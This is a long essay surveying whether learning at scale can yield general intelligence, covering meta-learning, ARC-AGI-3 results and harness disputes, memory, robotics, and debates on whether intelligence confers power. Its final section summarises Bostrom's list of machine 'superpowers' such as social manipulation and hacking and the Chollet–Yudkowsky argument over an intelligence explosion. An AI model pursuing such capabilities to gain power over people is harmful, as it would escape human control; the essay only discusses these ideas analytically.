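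Good starting weights count as a prior if a prior is anything a learner brings to a task. After seeing ten examples with at most four of each letter, the network handled strings with up to 51 of each. But a learned prior can be shallower than its designers intended. Michael Goodale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, after finding that practice on one well-chosen miniature language could help a network as much as practice on 5,000. The network seemed to have learned a useful mechanism, such as a way of counting, rather than a general preference for simplicity.

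Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to train a network in a different human skill, combining familiar words in new ways. In their made-up languages, one word might mean a red circle and another might mean "three times". After 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 81 percent of the time. The network, which had practised on many such languages, each with different word meanings, was correct about 82 percent of the time. It also made typical human mistakes, but only because the researchers had put these into the practice tasks. It failed completely on a standard test that required longer answers than any in its practice.

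People chose the practice tasks in all these experiments, so they were still supplying the prior indirectly. McCoy and Griffiths first had to write it out as a Bayesian model. The method becomes more useful when people can supply tasks without knowing which prior they will produce. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a program to find an update rule by training many agents on many games. The rule did better on Atari than any rule people had designed, including MuZero's, and it also worked in games outside the practice set. People still wrote the outer procedure that searched for the rule.

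Ordinary text may work as practice too. It is full of lists, translations and puzzles that a model can continue correctly only by picking up a pattern on the spot, which is how in-context learning seems to arise. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test BabyLM models through in-context learning but found that the models hadn't developed a reliable ability to do it. They cite earlier work that found the mechanism it requires in networks only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model that gets its learning ability from text therefore begins to learn quickly only after training on far more text than a child hears.

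### Languages that nobody speaks

A learner's prior also affects what it finds difficult. Chomsky has claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as they learn real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. Some versions had their words shuffled at random, and others had rules that depended on counting, such as placing a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models had more trouble with the altered languages than with English.

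Later work disputes what this means. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models had the most difficulty with randomly shuffled text but learned several other impossible languages easily. Randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn, so any learner would predict it badly, whatever its prior. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extends the test to more languages and finds that ease of learning does not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that two learners with different priors will learn different languages from the same input, and that a model may learn one that no human would.

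Language models could still help researchers find out what makes a language learnable. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) recommends training them on pairs of languages that differ in just one respect. Researchers can't run this experiment on people, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical and adult volunteers already speak a real language. But a model's difficulty in learning a language is evidence about children only if the model and children have similar priors, which critics doubt.

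Learning could still be enough even if a machine can learn languages that people can't, since the machine might learn all the human ones as well. It would probably need more data, though, because a learner that considers more possible grammars usually needs more sentences to rule out the wrong ones.

### What models can do without, and at what price

Researchers have measured the effect of removing a prior most clearly in vision. In 2020 a team at Google compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of images. The convolutional networks were better when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but the transformers overtook them with 300 million. The following year, another team got good results from vision transformers with the smaller collection, but they put some of the missing knowledge back through the data by adding cropped and altered copies of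 the pictures and using a convolutional network as a teacher.

Tree search can be replaced in a similar way. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level, at least in fast online games, without looking ahead. It learned from about 15 billion move evaluations produced by Stockfish, a chess program that searches very deeply, so its training still depended on search.

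Models have therefore managed without records of human games, game rules built into the search, convolution, or a built-in grammar for common constructions. Making up for the missing grammar took little, but replacing the other parts took millions of practice games, hundreds of millions of pictures, or help from another system that still had the missing part. Every experiment has still started with a network design, a goal and some procedure for improving.

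These successes are hard to extend to other abilities because the replacement for a missing prior comes from different sources in different tasks. Marcus makes a similar point about Go, chess and shogi, in which two players with opposite aims see the whole board and chance plays no part. He thinks a method that works for such games should become less effective as tasks become less like them, and gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game about forming alliances.

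The prediction has held up fairly well. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch on a version of Diplomacy without conversation. It became better than people at the two-player game, but in the usual seven-player game it developed a way of playing that did not fit with that of programs trained on human games. Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, finished in the top tenth of players in an online league, but it had learned from tens of thousands of human games and the conversations in them. A program can find good moves in Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins, but a good move in Diplomacy depends on what other people expect, which a program can't learn that way.

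## What current AI systems have learned and what they lack

Researchers run controlled training experiments on small models because each comparison requires training another model. The scaling claim concerns the largest systems, which cost too much to retrain for an experiment, so researchers have to judge them by the abilities they have after training. To test whether today's methods could produce every human ability, researchers first need a list of those abilities.

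### Two lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term AGI for systems whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as an educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from a century of correlations between test scores. The list has ten areas worth 10 points each, divided into narrower abilities with points of their own. Testers give a system tasks for each ability and add up the points it earns. A system with 100 points would count as AGI.

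| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 13 of its 30 extra points in mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing memories, which covers everyday requests such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or the ending of a story from the day before. GPT-5 could read a long document and answer questions about it, but would have to read it again the next day.

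Hendrycks and colleagues gave the areas equal weight to reward breadth. This choice has a fairly small effect on the total. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51. A more serious problem is that a total doesn't show which abilities are missing. A system with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90, and so would a system that lacked only hearing, yet most employers would rather have a deaf colleague than one who forgot everything overnight. A deaf professor could lose about a tenth of the points, although nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence.

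Tests made for people can also overstate what a machine can do. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so psychologists need to test only a small sample of abilities. A machine may do well on that sample and badly on related abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this by testing many narrow abilities separately, including some that people find trivial. But their list still follows psychologists' classification of human abilities. It gives 2 points out of 100 to understanding what other people know and think. It leaves out physical skill because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they describe the systems of mid-2025.

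Google DeepMind drew up a different list, of ten faculties, in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

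Burnell and colleagues want testers to use private tasks, so that no model can have seen the answers, and to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. They don't combine the faculties into a single score, which would require deciding how much memory should count relative to hearing.

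A system can have a profile above the human median on all ten faculties and still match fewer than half of people on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system would match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Then only one person in eleven is below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would match that person on all of them, while the other ten people would each beat it on at least one.

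The framework has not yet produced results, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues print are of imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. Learning, the faculty that matters most to the scaling claim, was therefore among the hardest to check. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public Google contest to build tests for these faculties.

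### Learning a game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning made up of 135 small video games, and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation follows Chollet's definition of intelligence and counts a system as AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player's figure can rise until something blocks it, and clicking on a green support removes it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players would need only basic expectations about objects, space, simple physics and things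 that act on purpose, much like the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to babies.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that each game was solved by someone.

A system gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. For a level it does finish, the score compares its number of moves with that of a typical person who also finished:

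level score = (person's moves / system's moves)²

If the person used for comparison took 10 moves, a system that took 20 scores 25 percent and one that took 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so the time a system spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

At launch, the best score on the private games was 0.5 percent. A system would score about that much by solving only the first of five levels, at human speed, in one game out of thirteen. Scores then rose very quickly.

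| Month in 2026 | System and developer | Harness | Score on private games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Standard | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the second July score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two September scores. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Many news stories compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*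 points out. TNW admits that it made the same comparison.

### Where the learning takes place

Astra's weights stay the same throughout a game, whichever harness it uses, so everything it learns about the game has to be in text or other stored data that the harness passes from one move to the next. The standard harness passes on the notes Astra keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. Neither harness contains advice about the games.

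OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol was held back by its harness, the software connecting it to the games. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold about 42 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

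According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. It also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions, and deciding what to write down is arguably part of the skill. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, since human testers didn't have their thoughts erased after every move.

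Keeping its reasoning helped Astra more than raising the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", and 62.7 percent on the standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum. The adapter runs also cost less.

A harness can also add human intelligence without making it obvious. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another public game the model scored 0 with or without it. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, only stops the model from losing what it has worked out.

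Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes, where a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records the next steps of a plan. In a separate trial where it could run its own programs, it wrote a small program to solve a maze, then added one for combat when guards appeared and another for moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so that trial isn't a fair comparison between them and Astra.

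In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues compared how people and models learn the public games. They asked 64 people to think aloud while playing and collected 144 successful games. They compared these with published records of language models playing the same games, including some with *VISTA* (2026), a harness that lets a model store and look up what it has seen.

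People and models approached the games in some similar ways. People compared the games to things they knew in 26 percent of their runs, and models did so in 22 percent of their successful runs. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model recognised something like peg solitaire. When they settled on a wrong rule, people later corrected it in 11 of 15 cases and models in 451 of 593. But half of the people's runs contained rough descriptions, such as "the enemy follows me", compared with 14 percent of the models' runs. Models wrote exact numbers more often, and people were more likely to explore without a particular hypothesis.

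These comparisons are uneven, because a model's log can record far more than a person says out loud, and a language model did much of the sorting. They still weaken the idea that the games test learning from core knowledge alone, because both people and models used knowledge of other games, and the models' knowledge covers a great many of them.

Astra's result is good evidence for the scaling claim, at least for these games. A system built on a language model learned unfamiliar rules from little experience, which critics had said such systems could not do. The result also fits the experiments on meta-learning, where earlier practice made later learning fast. But it isn't clear from the score whether the improvement came from more computing power, better training data or practice on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that such practice inflated scores on its two earlier tests. Google's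 Gemini 3 once used the correct number codes for the colours in those puzzles, although its instructions had not mentioned the codes or the name of the test.

### Learning that lasts

Astra carries what it learns about a game over to the next level, but the test doesn't check whether it carries anything over to another game or another day. Critics of language models most often mention the lack of this lasting, broader learning. Patel has compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has also never played.

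In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI developers pay companies to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But teaching these skills beforehand could still be useful in the first case. People go to school before they learn on the job, and it may be cheaper to teach a model to use spreadsheets once, before it is copied, than to have each copy learn separately.

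The simplest way for developers to make a model's learning last is to save notes and show them to the model later, as many chatbots now do. This works well for facts and explicit rules, such as how a company formats its accounts, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words. The model also has to read and interpret the notes again each time. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is therefore a poor measure of products that keep notes, although it may still be accurate for the underlying model.

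The alternative is to change the weights after release. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to teach a small language model the content of short passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages again. The model answered 32.7 percent correctly before any training and 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. When it had learned to write its own study notes and trained on those as well, it reached 47 percent. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at the earlier ones. Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks overwrite old knowledge in this way, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning therefore remains the best-supported example of an ability that current systems lack, although a model that can reread its own records can often do without it.

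### Learning from little experience

The evidence on sample efficiency depends on when one starts counting samples. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 52 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to solve the games.

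The comparison favors the machine in one way, because the testers received $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves. They had no financial reason to think hard before each move, and a system that thinks at length between moves will make fewer. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which suggests that the baseline is demanding for people too.

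Astra also uses a lot of computation to reduce the amount of experience it needs. Its run at the maximum setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in that private set. A human attempt cost the foundation roughly $13.

A trained model can now learn some new tasks from as little experience as a trained human. But it needs far more experience in total than a person does, even counting the years of experience that adult players bring to an unfamiliar game. Nobody has shown that an untrained model can learn as much from a childhood's worth of experience as a child does.

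### Physical skill

The data problem is most obvious in physical skill. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable record of how to handle objects. A video of someone tying a shoelace shows the movements but not how hard the fingers pull.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. It is hard to say how good this is without a figure for human workers, and sorting is only one task in an orderly place. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported a broader result: its robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although not reliably. After training in about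 a hundred homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a robot trained in that home.

Machines have done much worse on long jobs. In a 2025 contest with fifty simulated household tasks, such as clearing up after a party, the winning program scored 26 percent. Robots can evidently generalise from experience to new rooms, which supports the scaling claim. But each hour of that experience requires a robot and usually a human operator, while developers could copy most of their training text from the internet.

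### Dealing with other people

Language models do well on written questions about what other people think. GPT-5 got both available points for questions like whether a shopper will know that a sealed can contains mouldy crisps. Language models can also pass for human in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test, in which a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then decided which was which. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character and 36 percent of the time when it wasn't, so its success depended on people who knew what would seem human.

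Coordination is harder to test, because it takes place over time and the right move depends on the partner. In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play simple games repeatedly. In one game, two players prefer different events but would rather go together than alone. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when the researchers told it to predict the other player's choice before making its own, so it could already make the prediction but hadn't been using it.

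GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well take turns without prompting. Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among the areas that lack good tests, which limits what anyone can say about current systems. The written questions test whether a model knows what people think, and the games test whether it acts on that knowledge. A negotiator or a nurse needs to do both for months with the same people. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because its games have no human partners.

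### Limits that did not last

Critics have often been wrong about what AI systems could not learn. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 percent on Chollet's first ARC test from its release in 2019 until 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent. On the second test, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent with limited computing power, and Opus 5 now scores 90.4 percent.

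The best program in a preview of ARC-AGI-3 reached 12.58 percent. The same survey concluded from these early results that even systems good at static puzzles "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Astra's results came six months later. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* called its human data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not exist yet, but Astra has since beaten the human baseline in those data.

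Most of these accurately described the systems at the time, but people were wrong to treat a failure as a sign of a permanent limit. The foundation's general explanation at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was that leading models reason well only in subjects where they have a lot of knowledge and where training can check their answers exactly, while human reasoning has no such restriction. Astra's success in games deliberately designed to be unfamiliar counts against the first half of this explanation, unless OpenAI trained it on close imitations of them.

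ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, which is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, while in most of life people have to decide for themselves what counts as winning.

### Whose knowledge the models learn from

The computational linguist Anna Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that the success of language models does not bear out Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton warned researchers against building their own knowledge into their programs. Developers of language models build in very little, but they train the models on an enormous amount of human knowledge in the form of text.

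Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go is misleading because a game program can generate as many games as it needs and select which positions to practise, whereas someone has to write a text before a model can learn from it, and the text's quality depends on why they wrote it. Developers now select training data so that models do well on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. This method covers common patterns well, but rare ones remain a problem because nobody knows which of them the data contain.

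Rogers argues that training models on text they write themselves can teach them a format, such as how to write a summary, but can't supply the facts that go into the summary. She thinks models of human culture will always need new contributions from people, because the culture keeps changing.

Sutton partly agrees with her. In 2025 he called language models a way of using massive computation and "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and asked whether systems that learn from experience would overtake them. The same year, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, defended that prospect with the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with software that checks proofs.

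Language models can learn in a similar way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from text and rewarded it only for correct answers in a suitable format, without showing it human examples of step-by-step reasoning. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. So practice can add a great deal that isn't simply copied from people. Rogers's point about synthetic text doesn't apply to this kind of practice, because the answer key provides information that the model's own text doesn't.

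But DeepSeek's model had first been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and people had written the problems and answers used in its reinforcement learning. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to produce good solutions they could already reach, and added few new ones. The models trained this way solved more problems on the first attempt, but when each model got hundreds of attempts, the versions without this training solved more. The models tested were fairly small, and the result may not hold for longer training.

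Self-generated experience works best where a program can check the result, as a proof checker does in mathematics and a set of tests does in software. Rogers objects that a company would have to let a customer service model practise on customers, who would suffer from its mistakes. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* makes a different case for human data. Even if Sutton is right that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, a system that ignores what people already know has to rediscover it all. On that view, human text is an easily obtained prior, and developers would be foolish not to use it. This view also implies that the success of language models is evidence for learning from people on a vast scale, and much weaker evidence that a general learner could have found the same things on its own.

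## Whether more intelligent people and species succeed more

Forecasters who expect a machine to match or outdo people in practice must also assume that ability brings success. They usually point to our own species as evidence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position on Earth to having only a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals. If a modest gain in intelligence did so much for us, a further gain might do as much for a machine. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most for a machine: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls one of these a superpower only if the machine is much better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

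The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, denied that the human case supports a general rule that more intelligence brings more power. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than in our recent ancestors, but the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to be as far above us as we are above a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared with a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, while a human brain weighs only about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, yet elephants don't rule over mice. Weight is a crude measure, since much of an elephant's brain serves a very large body. Davis also complained that nobody has a good measure of intelligence across species, and without one it's hard to say that the human gain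 was modest.

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom's. Humans are far from all-powerful but have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and Bensinger argued that the same kind of advantage for a machine over humans would be enough for Bostrom's argument. The argument doesn't require an all-powerful machine, or that every gain in intelligence bring a matching gain in power. Bensinger added that the link between intelligence and power is trivial if "intelligence" is just a name for a certain kind of power, as it nearly is in Legg and Hutter's definition.

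Davis and Bensinger also disagreed about speed. Davis thought that running faster only saves time, because a machine that is ten times slower can do the same things if people are willing to wait. Bensinger answered that saving time is the advantage to worry about. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He conceded that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator would still have to wait for the accelerator to be built.

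That concession can make a big difference. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researcher spends 50 thinking and 50 waiting for cells to grow. If she thinks a million times faster, the project still takes just over 50 days, so she finishes only about twice as fast. If 90 of the 100 days were thinking, she would finish about ten times as fast. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. But a better thinker might also shorten the waiting by choosing more informative experiments and so needing fewer of them.

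### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI designs a slightly better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argues that this could not happen because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight arms. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a few thousand words and no writing. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part usually turns another part into the bottleneck, just as the fast researcher is held up by waiting for cells.

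Chollet also argued that if the brain were the main factor in solving problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "take over the world", but that they don't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but said it might need three days rather than three decades. People can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, and have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could probably also learn to steer a robot octopus from a console.

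He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to the point about high IQs: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These three solved problems that had defeated everyone else. They didn't take over the world, but Yudkowsky thinks this reveals little about machines, because their brains were not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. A chimpanzee that judged what was possible from the cleverest chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that nobody could reach the Moon. The three men also couldn't have had a complicated mental ability that other people lack. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the ability reliably. Complicated abilities therefore have to be common to nearly the whole species.

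Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players in three days. But feedback in most of life is much poorer than in Go. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become experts, while parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers often don't. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes much of this to feedback. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it rained. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether she was right about a prisoner, and never learns what would have happened if she had released those she kept in prison. A faster machine would have the same difficulty. Sotala still expects that AI could improve a good deal on human judgement, because even if prediction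 has limits, people may not be close to them.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet hasn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence would bring great power, because its evidence comes from Go, which is much easier to practise than politics or medicine.

### Test scores and later success

Psychologists can check at least part of Chollet's claim about intelligent people, because they have followed the careers of many people who took intelligence tests when young. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined the results of such studies. In the best studies, people took the test before age 19 and researchers recorded how they were doing after age 29. Test scores correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.45 with occupational status and 0.23 with income. Their parents' social and economic position predicted these outcomes almost as well, with correlations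 of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.18.

A correlation can be turned into a prediction for one person. Suppose test scores and some measure of success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. If someone's score is two standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 130, then

expected success = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average

Success 0.6 standard deviations above average is at about the 73rd percentile, while an IQ of 130 is at about the 98th. The prediction is also very uncertain, because success varies almost as much among people with an IQ of 130 as in the whole population (the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95 instead of 1). About 26 percent of them will be less successful than the average person.

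The same correlation matters more among the most successful people. About 24 percent of people with an IQ of 130 will be among the most successful 10 percent, and 3.5 percent will be among the most successful 1 percent, which is three and a half times the average person's chance. Intelligence can be an advantage even though it doesn't predict well how any one person will do.

### Job performance and the people who were not hired

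Researchers disagree more about how well test scores predict performance at work. For years they used a correlation of 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, mainly because they rejected earlier researchers' correction for range restriction.

Range restriction weakens a correlation when a study includes only people who are similar to each other. For example, height is an enormous advantage in basketball, but it poorly predicts which professional players score the most points, because the few short people who become professionals are exceptionally good at something else.

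A similar thing can happen when a firm hires people by their test scores. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance among all applicants, and the firm hires only the top-scoring half. The scores of those hired vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, so their correlation with performance is only about 0.33. A researcher who studies the firm's employees should therefore correct the 0.33 to 0.5 to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

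But if the firm had ignored the test and picked people at random, the correlation of 0.33 among its employees would also hold for applicants, and the same correction would wrongly raise it to 0.5. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often made this mistake, since most of the studies had tested existing employees who had not been hired using that test.

In-Sue Oh and colleagues objected in 2023 that scores may vary less among employees even if the employer never used a test. Firms select people by education and interviews, which are both related to test scores, and people who can't do the job tend to leave. If so, 0.31 is too low. Sackett and another group of colleagues later looked only at studies from this century and found an even lower correlation, 0.22. They suggested that the correlation was lower because teamwork now matters more and fewer of the jobs are in manufacturing.

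At a correlation of 0.51, test scores account for 26 percent of the variance in job performance, compared with about 10 percent at 0.31 and about 5 percent at 0.22. Most of the studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which depend partly on how well the supervisor gets on with the employee.

### The influence of family

The correlation between test scores and success doesn't show that intelligence causes success, because something else may cause both, which statisticians call confounding. For example, wealthy parents may pay for good schools that raise a child's score, and may later introduce her to an employer. Her score and her income would then both be high even if one had no effect on the other.

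One remedy is to compare siblings, who have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home. The political scientist Charles Murray found in 2002 that American siblings with higher test scores later earned more on average than their brothers and sisters. Family background therefore can't explain the whole correlation. But siblings also differ in health, personality and friends, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

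Education can also raise IQ, rather than the other way around. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and concluded that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. Studies that test people before they finish their education reduce this problem but don't remove it. Some colleges and employers also select people by their test scores, so a high score can help someone's career by getting her admitted or hired, whether or not her intelligence helps her afterwards.

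### Gifted children and top earners

Some researchers think that intelligence stops mattering above a certain level. Researchers have tested this by following children with exceptionally high scores on intelligence tests. Lewis Terman began the best-known study in 1921 with about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. As adults, they were much more likely than other people to have a degree and a professional career. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whose scores as boys had been too low for the study, both won the prize in physics. This is weak evidence that intelligence stops mattering, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that 1,500 very able people will probably not win any.

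Terman's team also compared the most and least successful men in the group. Their childhood IQs were similar, but the successful men had been more persistent and came from better-educated families. Everyone in the group had a high IQ, so this comparison is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter.

A later American study suggests that differences in ability matter even among the gifted. From 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley gave a college entrance test to children of about 12 or 13. Of 320 children who scored in the top one in 10,000, about 44 percent had a doctorate by age 38, compared with about 2 percent of the general population. Within the top 1 percent, children with scores near the top also later earned more patents and doctorates than those near the bottom. However, the children had received praise and extra teaching because of their scores, which may have helped them.

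*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their earlier scores on a compulsory military test. Ability rose strongly with wages overall, but levelled off above €60,000 a year at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023), the lead researcher's university, adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores. A co-author suggested to the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably explain much of who gets the highest wages.

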